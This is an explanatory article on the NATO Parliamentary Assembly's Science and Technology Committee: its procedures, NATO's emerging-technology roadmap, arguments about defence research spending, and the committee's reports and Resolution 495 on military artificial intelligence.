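# NATO Parliamentary Assembly Science and Technology Committee reports on emerging and disruptive technologies

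## The committee, its reports and NATO's 2019 technology roadmap

The Science and Technology Committee (STC) is one of five committees of the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, a consultative body of legislators from the 32 countries of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO). Each year it publishes a few reports on technologies that may change warfare. The 2017 to 2026 reports cover artificial intelligence (AI), hypersonic weapons, uncrewed vehicles and aircraft, space, biotechnology and quantum technologies, as well as how much NATO countries spend on research and how well they cooperate on it. Over the same period, NATO developed its own policy on what it calls emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs). An early landmark was the 2019 EDT Roadmap, which set seven priority areas. The committee's subjects overlap heavily with NATO's list, but the Assembly and NATO are separate institutions,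 and only NATO's member governments can turn that list into policy.

### The Assembly and its members

Parliamentarians set up the Assembly themselves in 1955 because they thought parliaments, as well as diplomats and soldiers, should have a role in the Cold War and transatlantic relations. In an account of the Assembly's origins for the journal *Connections*, Lunn notes that NATO's founding treaty does not mention such a body and that the Assembly has no formal status within NATO. NATO also describes it as independent, and as a link between the alliance and national parliaments.

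Delegates remain members of their own parliaments. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* (2021) bar members of governments and require each delegation to reflect the political balance at home, so delegations include politicians from both governing and opposition parties. In 2021 the Assembly had 269 members, with delegations ranging from three members for countries such as Iceland and Luxembourg to 36 for the United States. Now that Finland and Sweden are in NATO, the total is above 280, according to the Canadian NATO Parliamentary Association, which represents Canada's parliament in the Assembly.

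The STC is one of the two smallest committees. Under the 2021 rules it had 40 regular seats: seven for the United States, three each for France, Germany, Italy, Turkey and the United Kingdom, two each for Canada, Poland and Spain, and one each for twelve other countries. Nine countries with delegations of three or four people could also sit on every committee but vote in only three or four of the five. Legislators from some non-NATO countries, including Ukraine, may speak and propose amendments but not vote.

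Nothing the committee's members write is binding. Delegates speak and act on their own responsibility under Article 31 of the rules, and their statements do not commit their governments or parliaments. NATO makes its decisions in the North Atlantic Council, where member governments have seats but the Assembly does not. However, under arrangements that followed a 1967 Council decision, NATO's Secretary General responds to every recommendation and resolution the full Assembly adopts. Assembly members also vote in their national parliaments. Jens Stoltenberg, then Secretary General, told them in November 2022 that higher defence spending would need those parliaments to approve the budgets, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *68. Jahrestagung der Parlamentarischen Versammlung der NATO* (2023), the German delegation's record of the 2022 annual session.

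### From a draft to an adopted report

A rapporteur is the legislator who drafts and presents a report. Each autumn the committee elects a general rapporteur and may add special rapporteurs for particular subjects. Its Sub-Committee on Technology Trends and Security also has a rapporteur, and that sub-committee's reports have the code STCTTS in their document numbers. Nobody may hold the same post for more than three consecutive years. The rapporteur's name goes on the cover, but according to NATO, the Assembly's small staff in Brussels does much of the research and analysis.

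*Strengthening Alliance S&T Resilience* (Ghani, 2022), for example, discussed how NATO countries could protect their research from spying, shortages of raw materials and rival technical standards. The version cited here, dated 9 May 2022, was a preliminary draft by Nusrat Ghani, a British legislator who was then general rapporteur. A preliminary draft represents only its rapporteur's views. Ghani drew only on public sources and unclassified Assembly meetings, so readers can follow up the references, but they should not expect the committee to know what intelligence services know.

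The staff must send drafts to the delegations at least four weeks before a meeting. Committee members discuss them in spring and the rapporteur revises them over the summer. The rapporteur largely decides how much to revise, since the rules ask rapporteurs to take account of members' remarks "in whatever form they deem appropriate". At the annual session in autumn, the committee debates the revised version and votes on amendments. It can then adopt the report by simple majority, reject it, or merely take note of it. The Assembly publishes only adopted reports.

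By the autumn of 2022 Ghani was no longer the rapporteur, and Sven Clement of Luxembourg presented the revised draft to the committee in Madrid on 20 November. Neither the German nor the Canadian delegation explained the change, but under the rules, when a rapporteur cannot finish a term, the committee's chair appoints an acting one until the next annual session. Much of the substance seems to have stayed the same. Clement named four essentials for research in the alliance, and three of them (protection from espionage, access to raw materials, and standards) match the three challenges in Ghani's draft. The fourth was a clear set of priorities with joint research projects.

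The German Bundestag recorded one intervention from the floor, by the Hungarian delegate Agnes Vadai on Chinese and Russian spying at universities, but no vote. The Canadian NATO Parliamentary Association lists the finished report among the committee's three for that year, with a link to the Assembly's site, and under the rules publication implies adoption. The linked page's address still contains Ghani's name, although the report is now under Clement's.

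That Sunday the committee also heard two Spanish speakers, considered two further reports, passed a resolution and elected its officers. Clement presented one of the other reports, on climate technology, and Njall Trausti Fridbertsson of Iceland presented the third, so two of the Assembly's smallest delegations presented everything the committee produced. With such a full agenda, members are unlikely to have scrutinized the reports in detail at the meeting. An adopted report is probably best read as the work of a rapporteur and staff that a majority of the committee did not object to.

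The process ends there for a report, and the full Assembly does not vote on it. A resolution is a separate text of recommendations to governments and parliaments, and the committee must approve it before it goes to the plenary sitting of the whole Assembly. In committee, an amendment needs the support of three delegates from three countries or of a head of delegation. In the plenary, an amendment needs the support of five delegates from at least three countries or of a head of delegation, and a tied vote defeats the proposal.

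The committee's only resolution of 2022 concerned climate change and security. Clement presented it on 20 November, the committee adopted it with amendments, and the plenary adopted it the next day. It is Resolution 480 in the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Policy Recommendations Adopted in 2022* (2022). Because the plenary adopted it, its recommendations carry the authority of the whole Assembly. The committee put forward no resolution on the resilience of science and technology, so the recommendations in its report on that subject carry only the committee's authority. The Assembly's recommendations on uncrewed warfare also carry its full authority, because it adopted a resolution on the subject in plenary on 13 October 2025.

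### The technologies on NATO's list

NATO uses the phrase "emerging and disruptive technologies" for new technologies that it expects to change how its forces and their opponents operate. "Emerging" refers to a technology's immaturity and "disruptive" to its effects. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Defence Ministers Meeting* (2019) emphasizes the effects, describing these technologies as quickly altering existing ones, upsetting established methods, and potentially being a threat to the alliance as well as an opportunity. That definition sets no threshold for the speed or size of the change, and in practice NATO's list of priority areas largely determines which technologies count.

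The history of the list begins at Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command responsible for adapting the alliance's forces to future needs. In 2018, the command started an EDT Roadmap, built around rapid demonstrations under realistic operating conditions, to find out how new technologies could help NATO and how they could be used against it. At a meeting in Brussels in June 2019, defence ministers discussed the security implications of new technologies and heard from General Lanata, the head of the command.

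That December, NATO's leaders met in London and agreed an Emerging and Disruptive Technology Implementation Roadmap, according to the policy timeline on NATO's web page *Innovation and technology adoption*. The leaders' plan had a broader purpose than the command's demonstrations. It was meant to organise NATO's work by technology area and to help member countries consider the consequences for deterrence, defence and the capabilities they would need. It is not clear from either text how the command's roadmap turned into the leaders' one.

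The usual history includes a step in between, in which defence ministers took up the Roadmap in October 2019. NATO's timeline does not list this step, but it starts only in December 2019, so the omission is weak evidence that the step never happened. NATO's account directly supports only the leaders' approval.

The seven original areas were:

- data;
- AI;
- autonomy, meaning machines that can act without continuous human control;
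- quantum technologies, which use the physics of very small systems for sensing, computing and communication;
- biotechnology and human enhancement;
- hypersonic technologies, for flight at more than five times the speed of sound;
- space.

These areas differ in kind. Hypersonics is a class of weapons and vehicles. Space is a place where forces operate, and in the same month leaders declared it an operational domain alongside land, sea, air and cyberspace. Nearly all the other areas depend on data.

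Defence ministers have changed the list twice since then. In February 2022 they added novel materials and manufacturing as one area and energy and propulsion as another. In February 2023 they added next-generation communications networks and removed data, saying it had become part of NATO's ordinary work, which left nine areas. The term "NATO's EDTs" may therefore refer to different lists in committee reports from 2019 and 2024.

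### Did the committee get there first?

The committee was early on some of this. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly adopted the committee's resolution on NATO's technological edge, the military advantage of having or using better technology, before the Roadmap existed in any form. The committee adopted its report on AI at the Assembly's 2019 annual session in London, about two months before the leaders met in the same city.

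| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2017 | Assembly plenary, Bucharest | Adopted the committee's resolution on the technological edge |
| 2018 | Allied Command Transformation | Began the EDT Roadmap |
| 26–27 June 2019 | NATO defence ministers, Brussels | Discussed the security implications of new technologies |
| 13 October 2019 | Science and Technology Committee, London | Adopted its report on AI |
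| October 2019 | NATO defence ministers | Took up the Roadmap, by the usual account |
| December 2019 | NATO leaders, London | Agreed the Implementation Roadmap and its seven areas |

The AI report cannot have started the Roadmap, because the command's work was under way the year before and ministers had already discussed the subject in June. The report could in principle have affected the final wording, but there is no evidence of this in NATO's timeline. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly claims in general terms that its resolutions and reports help shape how NATO responds to threats.

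The 2017 resolution is a better candidate because it came before the command's work. But legislators and NATO staff were watching the same technologies. NATO officials address the Assembly's committees, and the Assembly's secretariat works closely with NATO, so an idea that appears first in a committee paper may have come from a NATO briefing.

Another reason for caution is that the Assembly makes so many recommendations that some will resemble whatever NATO does next. In 2022 alone, the five committees produced sixteen reports and the plenary adopted six resolutions. After NATO issued its 2022 Strategic Concept, which states its main tasks, the NATO Parliamentary Assembly compared the text with its own earlier recommendations and pointed out where they agreed. They could agree because NATO followed the Assembly's advice or because both reached the same view separately.

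A NATO paper that cites a resolution, or a reply from the Secretary General that promises a specific change, would be more convincing evidence. The closest item in NATO's timeline is an entry for June 2020, when Stoltenberg set out priorities that included innovation and critical technologies. The entry records prior consultation with parliamentarians from member countries, outside experts, civil society and young leaders. It does not name the committee or identify anything the parliamentarians changed.

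### What NATO built after the Roadmap

In February 2021 defence ministers endorsed *Foster and Protect*, an implementation strategy for the seven areas. Under "foster", NATO countries are to develop and adopt dual-use technologies, meaning commercial products that also have military uses. Under "protect", they are to defend themselves against hostile use of the same technologies and keep rivals from interfering with their companies and researchers. NATO then made plans for individual areas, including AI in 2021, autonomy in 2022, quantum technologies in 2023 and biotechnology in 2024.

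NATO already had the Science and Technology Organization (STO), a network of more than 6,000 scientists, for shared defence research. On 5 June 2025, defence ministers adopted a new strategy for this work, which, according to NATO (2025), treats science and technology as central to keeping the alliance's military edge. NATO had lacked a way to work with young companies that had never sold to armed forces, so in June 2021 its leaders agreed to create two bodies for that purpose.

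The first, the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), runs competitions in which companies propose technologies for a given defence or security problem. In November 2023, it chose 44 companies from more than 1,300 applicants for its first cohort. By March 2024, it planned to have 23 accelerator sites, where companies get support, and 182 test centres, in 28 countries. The second, the NATO Innovation Fund, is a one-billion-euro venture capital fund that invests in start-ups. It belongs to the 24 of NATO's 32 members that chose to take part.

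In March 2021, three months before the leaders' decision, a panel of twelve outside experts recommended a network of innovation centres and new ways of financing companies. But according to NATO's own timeline, both bodies had begun to take shape in June 2020, the month before the Secretary General appointed the panel. For NATO's official advisers too, a recommendation made before the decision does not prove that they influenced it.

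Later measures focus more on getting products into service than on choosing technologies to watch. The Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which leaders endorsed in The Hague in June 2025, aims for armed forces to adopt and integrate new technological products within 24 months. It offers member countries shared objectives, examples of good procurement practice and NATO standards of approval, so that buyers can trust new products more. National governments still do the purchasing, and the plan can speed it up only as far as they change their procedures and accept more risk. In Ankara in July 2026, leaders added a package to help newer suppliers expand production, including NATO's first public statement of the capabilities its members want to buy.

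## The argument for a technological edge, research spending and cooperation

Since 2017 the committee has used much the same argument to explain why NATO countries should put more money and effort into military technology. It runs roughly as follows:

1. NATO's technological lead over Russia, China and other opponents is shrinking.
2. Private companies, rather than governments, now drive most innovation.
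3. NATO countries must therefore spend more, bring new technology into service faster, and share more of their research.

The rapporteurs support the claim about private companies fairly well. The claim that the lead is shrinking is harder to check, and the three recommendations at the end are not always consistent with each other.

### A lead that keeps eroding

In the abstract of *Maintaining NATO's Technology Edge*, the US congressman Thomas Marino (2017) described Russia as once again a strategic competitor, China as a rising power, and advanced weapons as spreading. According to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Military tech edge at risk, NATO member governments warned* (2017), he told the committee in Bucharest that NATO's edge was eroding and that its armed forces often struggled to keep up with innovation. His main remedy was for governments to keep their promise to move towards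 spending 2% of gross domestic product (GDP) on defence.

Two speakers at the same session gave further reasons. Thomas Killion, then NATO's chief scientist, said that private companies led the technological revolution and paid scientists salaries that governments could not match. Martin Hill, who chaired the NATO Industrial Advisory Group, warned that the defence industry would disappear without investment. Hill spoke for an industry that gains from higher spending. Spending has since risen, so his warning cannot be tested.

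The Canadian legislator Leona Alleslev wrote the follow-up report in 2018. Its abstract cites the committee's worry that the edge was eroding and describes the report's aims as identifying the obstacles and lending political support to removing them. NATO (2018) gave a similar diagnosis in its science and technology strategy, blaming advances in dual-use technology, the worldwide spread of commercial products, and growing civilian and offshore research.

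By September 2020 Alleslev was describing the edge as "rapidly eroding", but she said in the same presentation that NATO countries were still second to none in many areas of research. Nusrat Ghani wrote in her 2022 draft on resilience that China was catching up in some areas. In 2026, Thordis Kolbrun Reykfjord Gylfadottir of Iceland opened the abstract of her planned report on research security by stating that NATO countries lead the world with top research institutions.

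Nine years of erosion should eventually end the lead, or at least allow the rapporteurs to say how much of it remains. These drafts and abstracts contain no measure of the lead that can be compared from year to year. Ghani cited an index of countries' AI capacity that ranked China second and Russia 32nd, but one ranking cannot show a trend. The statements are compatible if the lead was very large to begin with, or if "edge" means equipment in service rather than research. Alleslev's 2020 argument suggests the second explanation.

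According to NATO's *Redefining Warfare* (2024), the US defence budget accounted for more than 36% of world R&D spending in 1960 and accounts for 3% now. Much of that fall probably came from the growth of commercial research and of other economies rather than from cuts to Pentagon research. The figures therefore show that defence ministries no longer dominate research, but they are weak evidence that those ministries spend too little.

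Ghani wrote that software, commercial space travel and quantum computing receive much more private than public money. She made exceptions for hypersonic missiles and stealth, where governments still lead, and for basic research, which companies sometimes neglect. CEPS (2024), a Brussels think tank, wrote that companies whose products come out of scientific research put off both private investors and public funders because they need a lot of capital and take years to develop anything.

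### China, Russia and supply chains

Ghani's draft has the fullest comparison with NATO's rivals. China planned to raise its total R&D spending by at least 7% a year from 2021 to 2025, or about 40% over five years. It raised its military budget by 6.8% in 2021. It wanted to modernise its armed forces by 2027 and lead the world in AI by 2030. It also tries to bring its armed forces closer to universities and companies under a policy called military-civil fusion. Ghani called China the most serious competitor in science and technology, but thought it unclear how successful the investments would be.

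Ghani put the military share of Russia's R&D funding at about 30–40%, against 2.8% in Germany and 6.4% in France. These shares do not show which country spends more on military research. For example, 35% of a research budget of 20 billion is the same amount as 7% of a budget of 100 billion. Ghani also described ageing laboratories in Russia, too little funding, scientists leaving the country, and research cut off from production. Russia was strong in a few fields, such as hypersonics, but its example suggests that a high military share is a poor substitute for a healthy civilian sector.

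Ghani's draft also covered materials and components, where research spending helps less directly. An F-35 fighter contains 417 kilograms of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and magnets, and a Virginia-class submarine contains 4,173. More than 85% of the world's supply came from China, which had restricted sales to Japan in 2010 during a territorial dispute. Ghani wanted NATO countries to identify their critical supply chains, monitor their dependence on foreign components, and develop strategies to reduce China's dominance of the rare earth supply.

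The committee returned to this problem in 2024 with a report by Njall Trausti Fridbertsson on China and semiconductors, the chips that nearly all modern weapons need. The published opening of the abstract places the subject in a period of strategic competition and mentions AI, quantum technologies and robotics, but contains no figures or recommendations.

The same year, the Assembly's Economics and Security Committee reported in Resolution 493 that at least 92% of the capacity to make the most advanced chips was in Taiwan (NATO Parliamentary Assembly, *Policy Recommendations Adopted in 2024*, 2024). The resolution welcomed new chip factories in North America, Europe, Japan and South Korea, and asked governments to work with partners in the Indo-Pacific to secure supplies. Even a country that led the world in chip design could be unable to equip its forces if it lost access to Taiwan's factories.

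### Inventing and adopting

When Alleslev presented her draft on defence innovation to the committee in September 2020, she said NATO countries were "not so much in a technology race but in a technology adoption race" (NATO Parliamentary Assembly, *NATO Parliamentarians Highlight Need to Speed Up Defence Innovation*, 2020).

A country wins a race to invent by making a technology work first, and the obvious way to do that is to fund more research. In a race to adopt, both sides can already get the technology, often from a shop or a commercial supplier. The winner is the first to buy it in quantity, connect it to existing equipment, train people to use it and change tactics to suit. A country can win the first race and lose the second, which would explain how Alleslev could say in the same speech that NATO's research was second to none and that its edge was rapidly eroding.

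Alleslev's recommendations mostly concerned the gap between research and use. She wanted "seed money" for demonstrations and quick studies, better strategic planning, and officials more willing to take risks. But she also blamed past cuts to military innovation funding, an explanation that concerns the race to invent technology rather than the difficulty of putting it to use. In the abstract of the finished report, she promised a brief overview of the challenges and ideas for how NATO could add more value.

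Ghani developed the point two years later with an example from Norway. When Norway bought the F-35, its armed forces had to change their military concepts completely because the aircraft required new methods, so the purchase was only the beginning of adoption. She also quoted an advisory board to the US Department of Defense, which concluded in 2018 that the department "does not have an innovation problem; it has an innovation adoption problem".

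Start-ups are also difficult to work with. Ghani noted that about 90% of those in Silicon Valley fail, and that a young company may not pursue a customer that takes years to sign a contract. Following the analysts Paul Scharre and Ainikki Riikonen, she suggested dividing public investment three ways. Governments would copy the private sector's pace and methods for information technology, keep funding military technologies that companies struggle to provide, and fund some risky ideas that could have revolutionary effects. This is more helpful than a general call to spend more, although she did not say how much should go to each.

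Sven Clement's planned 2026 report on financing and procurement addresses the same problem after several years of rising budgets. In the abstract, he describes a "valley of death" between a working prototype and a long-term government contract, where many defence start-ups run out of money. He gives slow or inflexible funding as one reason higher defence investment does not produce better equipment. The report is meant to recommend good practice in procurement and raising capital, especially for small companies.

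If adoption is the main bottleneck, more research money could make it worse by producing more prototypes that nobody buys. CEPA, a US think tank, draws this conclusion and recommends that NATO, the EU and their members concentrate funding on procurement and adoption rather than strictly on R&D. The committee's rapporteurs have generally asked for both.

### What the Assembly asked governments to spend

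The requests for money have been frequent and, on research, vague:

| Date | Text | Request |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Resolution on the technological edge | More than 20% of defence budgets for major equipment, including related R&D |
| May 2022 | Ghani's draft report | More investment in critical technologies, particularly cybersecurity, maritime and satellite technology |
| May 2024 | Declaration 490 | At least 2% of GDP for defence and 20% of that for major equipment, with R&D "appropriately funded" |
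| November 2024 | Resolution 493 | The public funding "needed" for technological advances with military uses |

In May 2025 the NATO Parliamentary Assembly (2025) also called for "substantial and across-the-board increases in defence spending". None of these texts sets an amount or share for research.

The 20% guideline comes closest to a target for R&D spending. It includes R&D related to major equipment, as the 2017 resolution shows, but sets no minimum for that R&D. A country with a GDP of 500 billion that spends 2% on defence has a defence budget of 10 billion. Under the guideline, at least 2 billion of that should go to major equipment and related R&D.

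The country could meet the guideline by spending the whole 2 billion on finished aircraft from abroad and nothing on research. It could also meet it with 1.5 billion of purchases and 500 million of related research. But if it spent 1.7 billion on equipment and 400 million on basic research unconnected to any major weapon, it would be putting more into technology overall. On a literal reading, it would still reach only 17% and miss the guideline.

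In The Hague in June 2025, NATO leaders agreed to spend at least 3.5% of GDP on core defence by 2035, but this larger target still sets no minimum for research. For the same country, 3.5% of GDP is 17.5 billion, and the 20% for equipment is 3.5 billion, an increase of 1.5 billion. The leaders also set aside up to 1.5% of GDP for wider security needs, including innovation, again without a fixed share for research.

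Governments could set a more specific target. In 2007, EU defence ministers agreed a collective benchmark of 2% of defence spending for research and technology, the earlier stages of R&D. In the example, that would be 200 million under the old NATO target and 350 million under the new one. The 2% figure may not be right, and a fixed share can encourage governments to relabel other spending as research, but a legislator could at least check whether a government had met the target.

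Checking is difficult because NATO's regular spending tables combine major equipment and related R&D. National figures are patchy. Ghani reported that the United Kingdom had planned at least £6.6 billion of defence R&D for 2021 to 2025, and that the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint R&D, had a budget of roughly €8 billion. Friends of Europe's *Defence Science and Technology* reports that the British government more recently allocated £25 billion to science and technology over a decade. These sums cover different periods and kinds of research, so adding them up would not give an allied total.

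The lack of a figure matters more for legislators than it would for a think tank, because legislators vote on national budgets. The Brussels Times' *Rutte stresses NATO progress in Parliamentary Assembly speech* (2026) reports that Mark Rutte, Stoltenberg's successor as Secretary General, reminded them of that power in November 2026. They can't easily hold a government to "appropriately funded", since almost any minister could claim to have achieved it.

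### Could the spending help rivals?

The NATO Defense College, NATO's academy for officers and officials, raises a more basic objection in its paper "NATO-mation". Heavy investment in technologies that spread fast can end up subsidising rivals. The country that goes first pays for the failures as well as the successes. Once a technology works, rivals can buy it, copy it, hire its developers or steal the designs, usually for less than the original cost. A billion euros of research may be a bargain if it buys a ten-year lead, but if rivals catch up in one year, they have received most of the benefit and can spend the savings on something else.

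The committee's own analysis strengthens this objection. Alleslev said that commercial technology was giving even non-state groups useful military capabilities, and this kind of technology spreads fastest. Ghani described how hackers whom investigators linked to China stole information on the F-35 from Lockheed Martin over several years, and how China later produced a similar-looking fighter, the J-31.

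However, similar appearance is weak evidence of similar performance. Ghani's bibliography includes "Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet", which her draft does not discuss. In that article, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that advanced weapons have become too complex for imitators to reproduce from stolen designs alone. Imitators also need experience, suppliers and skilled workers, which take years to build up. On that view, the objection applies much more to software and small drones than to stealth aircraft or submarines.

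Alleslev's distinction best answers the objection. A technology that companies are developing for civilian customers will spread whether or not defence ministries invest in it, so holding back would leave rivals with the technology and NATO forces without it. The ability to use it well spreads less easily, because training, tactics and connections between systems are specific to each armed force. Norway's new concepts for the F-35, for example, would be of limited use to a country with other aircraft. Spending on adoption should therefore help rivals less than spending on inventions they can copy.

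This reply still supports higher spending, but for different purposes. Governments would pay for research mainly where companies will not and where copying is hard, and would otherwise concentrate on buying and using commercial technology quickly. It also depends on NATO countries being able to adopt technology faster than their rivals. Ghani quoted the view that the most agile bureaucracy may beat the best technology, but that bureaucracy may not be in a NATO country. China's military-civil fusion is also an attempt to adopt technology faster.

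### Sharing research and protecting it

Cooperation has been part of the argument from the start. The 2017 resolution encouraged governments to share more information on defence R&D and asked the EU to make sure its new defence fund complemented NATO's work. In 2020 Alleslev wanted more support for NATO's research network because it helps countries avoid duplication and gain economies of scale. Ghani found that by 2022 the EU and NATO had consulted each other only twice on their plans for new technologies.

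Ghani thought sharing was particularly useful for smaller countries, which can specialise in a niche. Her example was Poland, whose biggest export partner for some critical defence technologies was the United States. The director of NATO's Collaboration Support Office told her in an interview that this would have been impossible without NATO's innovation network. That is a strong claim from someone whose job is to promote collaboration, and the draft has no comparison to support it.

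Sharing results can also give a finance ministry less reason to fund its country's own research, since the country will receive its allies' results anyway. NATO cannot make up the difference because its research depends on continued investment by member countries, as it acknowledges in its science strategy (NATO, 2025).

The harder conflict is between openness and security. Ghani quoted with approval the view that innovation requires open networks, yet much of her draft is about how China exploits them. She described spying by professors, researchers, company employees and students who have no intelligence background but know which results are valuable. Chinese law can oblige citizens and organisations to help the intelligence services. Excluding everyone who might come under such pressure would reduce the risk, but it would also shut out many scientists with no connection to spying, and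 Ghani wanted NATO countries to recruit more people with scientific and technical skills.

In 2020, Alleslev had proposed a narrower approach, in which governments would coordinate export controls and the screening of foreign investments, act together against theft of intellectual property, and restrict collaboration with military-linked or otherwise problematic institutions in China and Russia. Restricting collaboration by institution instead of nationality seems fairer and less harmful. But military-civil fusion is designed to blur the line between military and civilian laboratories, so governments would still disagree about which institutions to restrict.

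Resolution 493 addressed the same trade-off for commerce. The Assembly complained that Western governments had devoted too few resources to enforcing export controls, and that restricted goods reached rivals through resale in other countries. It asked governments to coordinate controls on dual-use technologies while avoiding rules so strict that they hinder innovation and raise prices. It called for "workable balances" but did not specify how to find them.

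Gylfadottir's 2026 report is the committee's first devoted to research security. In the abstract, she asks how NATO countries can balance scientific diplomacy, academic freedom and rapid adoption with protecting their research, so that it does not strengthen China's defence industry while China supports Russia's war in Ukraine. She describes research security as primarily a national responsibility, but adds that the alliance's knowledge is only as safe as its weakest link. These points are hard to reconcile, because the more research allies share, the more each depends on precautions that only the others control. Allies could make access to sensitive joint projects conditional on common security standards, but this would exclude some of the smaller countries that Ghani expected to benefit most.

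Gylfadottir's and Clement's final recommendations are not yet known. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly has published planning abstracts for both reports and said the full texts would follow their adoption at the annual session. The session took place in Berlin, where Rutte spoke on 23 November (NATO, 2026). As of early December, it was unclear whether the committee had adopted either report there.

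## The reports and resolution on artificial intelligence

The committee's main texts on AI are Matej Tonin's report of 2019, Sven Clement's report of 2024 and Resolution 495, which the whole Assembly adopted in Montréal on 25 November 2024. By 2024 the legislators wanted NATO countries to lead in military AI and use it with restraint. These aims are compatible on testing and bias but harder to reconcile when waiting for a person's approval slows a weapon down. The resolution gives little guidance on that case.

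### Tonin's two conclusions

In October 2018, a committee delegation of 19 legislators from 15 countries visited San Diego and Silicon Valley. They heard from a US Navy research centre, the Pentagon's innovation unit, Google, Facebook and companies that sell AI to armed forces. One of these companies, Uptake, was saving the US Army about $23 million a year on maintaining its Bradley fighting vehicles, according to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Artificial intelligence central to all future defence capabilities* (2018). The delegates also learned that Google's new ethical principles had led it to opt out of working with the US Department of Defense.

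A year later, Tonin, a Slovenian legislator, completed *Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Tonin 2019; document 149 STCTTS 19 E rev. 1 fin). According to its abstract, the report concentrates on two military uses. The first is information and decision support, in which software sorts data from sensors and other sources and may suggest what a commander should do. The second is robotic and autonomous systems. The abstract also lists technical problems, unspecified "potential strategic implications" and the debate about lethal autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without further human action.

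Tonin concluded that the alliance's leading defence innovators must keep their position by investing in military AI research, and that the AI gap between allies must remain "small enough to be bridged by interoperability". Doing both is hard because the leaders' investment tends to widen the gap.

Suppose Country A's drones use AI to find possible targets and pass them to Country B's artillery. The labels don't match, because A's software classes vehicles as "armoured" or "unarmoured" and B's classes them as "tracked" or "wheeled". A's law requires the raw video to stay on A's servers, so B can't check the labels against it. The two programs also can't connect, so an officer in Country B types in each report by hand, which takes five minutes. If A's drones find 60 possible targets an hour, the officer can enter only 12 of them in that time, leaving a backlog of 48.

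Shared labels, an agreement about the video and a common interface might cut the work to one minute per target. The officer could then deal with all 60, and interoperability would have made up for the gap between the two countries. But if Country A keeps investing, as Tonin advised, and its drones soon find 300 targets an hour, the officer has 12 seconds for each. Country B must then buy better software of its own, ignore most of what its ally sends, or approve targets with hardly any checking.

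Country A could share its software instead, although it might worry about leaks or want to protect its companies. The abstract gives no measure of how large a gap interoperability can bridge, and this probably differs by task. A maintenance program that only one ally uses causes the others few problems, but a shared picture of the battlefield is much more demanding.

### What changed by 2024

Tonin wrote that AI "could impact every sphere and degree of warfare". Five years later, Clement treated AI's spread through the armed forces as irreversible, according to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Annual Presidential Report 2024* (2024). He wanted NATO, as a democratic alliance, to balance political and military considerations so that its members could use AI legally and ethically while "reaping military rewards".

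Clement also emphasized the competition, saying that Russia and China both treat AI as a priority and that China sees it as a key to building much more powerful armed forces. Theo Francken, who led the Belgian delegation in Montréal, recorded these points in his report on the session to the Belgian parliament, *Assemblée parlementaire de l'OTAN* (Francken, 2024).

The 2019 abstract and the brief 2024 summaries show what each rapporteur stressed, but not everything he covered. The change in emphasis is still plausible because NATO adopted its first AI strategy between the two reports, and tools such as ChatGPT brought generative AI, which produces text, code and images, into general use. Governments also began holding international summits on responsible military AI.

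Armed forces will almost certainly keep using AI for maintenance, translation and sorting intelligence, but that does not make its use "irreversible" for every task. Governments can still rule out particular uses, as the Assembly wanted them to do for nuclear weapons.

### What Resolution 495 asks governments to do

Resolution 495 has a twelve-paragraph preamble setting out the members' views, followed by ten requests. Two of its most striking passages, on autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons, are only in the preamble.

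| Subject | View in the preamble | Request to governments and parliaments |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | An international convention on the use of AI in them is needed | None specific; support "inclusive and universal norms and standards" for military AI |
| Nuclear weapons | People must keep control over the decision to use them | None |
| Differences between allies | None | Ensure that every ally reaches a minimum level of "AI adaptation" |
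| Common standards | None | Develop and enforce joint operational and tactical standards |
| Oversight | Rapid change makes civilian oversight difficult | Involve military, civilian and regulatory representatives when adapting commercial products |
| China and Russia | They have fewer democratic and ethical constraints, and may not follow international initiatives | None |

A government could therefore carry out all ten requests without supporting a convention. It could meet the request on norms and standards by signing a non-binding declaration. The preamble still matters, because the plenary adopted it with the rest of the resolution and the word "reaffirming" presents support for the convention as a position the Assembly already held. But Francken's summary of the resolution for the Belgian parliament covers the technological lead, common standards and the balance between military and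 political aims, and leaves out the convention and nuclear weapons.

The wording on the convention is also modest. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly wanted a convention "governing the use of AI" in these weapons. Such a convention could ban the weapons, limit where and when forces may use them, or only require testing.

The Assembly's requests on standards and minimum adaptation respond to Tonin's worry about the gap between allies. It named misaligned data, data sovereignty and gaps in system integration as obstacles. In the example, these are the mismatched labels, the video that can't leave Country A and the programs that can't connect. The Assembly also asked governments to consider how smaller allies could contribute to standardisation. However, it did not define minimum adaptation, so nobody can tell which allies fall short.

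On ethical oversight, the Assembly wanted governments to draw on private expertise to reduce bias and to give funding preference to start-ups that follow NATO's ethical and legal principles. It did not suggest that overseers should be able to stop a purchase, and it did not mention parliamentary defence committees. The second omission is odd because the legislators had just observed that civilian oversight was struggling to keep up.

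### NATO's strategies and principles

The principles in question come from NATO's 2021 AI strategy. Its members agreed that the AI applications they develop or consider using will follow six principles:

- lawfulness, including compliance with the laws of war and, where they apply, human rights law;
- responsibility and accountability, with clear human responsibility for what a system does;
- explainability and traceability, so that people can understand and review a system;
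- reliability, with defined uses and with testing throughout a system's life;
- governability, meaning that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off;
- bias mitigation, in both the applications and their data.

NATO's AI principles closely follow the Pentagon's, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). The United States therefore probably had to change little to accept them. NATO also said that the principles do not replace any existing national or international obligation.

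NATO (2024) released a revised AI strategy on 10 July 2024, four months before the Assembly adopted Resolution 495. The six principles stayed the same. The published summary adds generative AI, which NATO wanted to use "as soon as possible" where applicable, and puts more weight on testing and good data. It also covers disinformation, AI's energy use and a possible shortage of public data for training new models.

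The Assembly's resolution welcomed the revision and reaffirmed the principles, so most of its requests support work that NATO had already begun. NATO had gone further than the resolution on minimum adaptation by planning "measurable steps" to bring AI into its members' forces through its defence planning process, in which the allies agree what each should provide. If the Assembly wanted a verifiable minimum, it could have asked for one to be set in that process.

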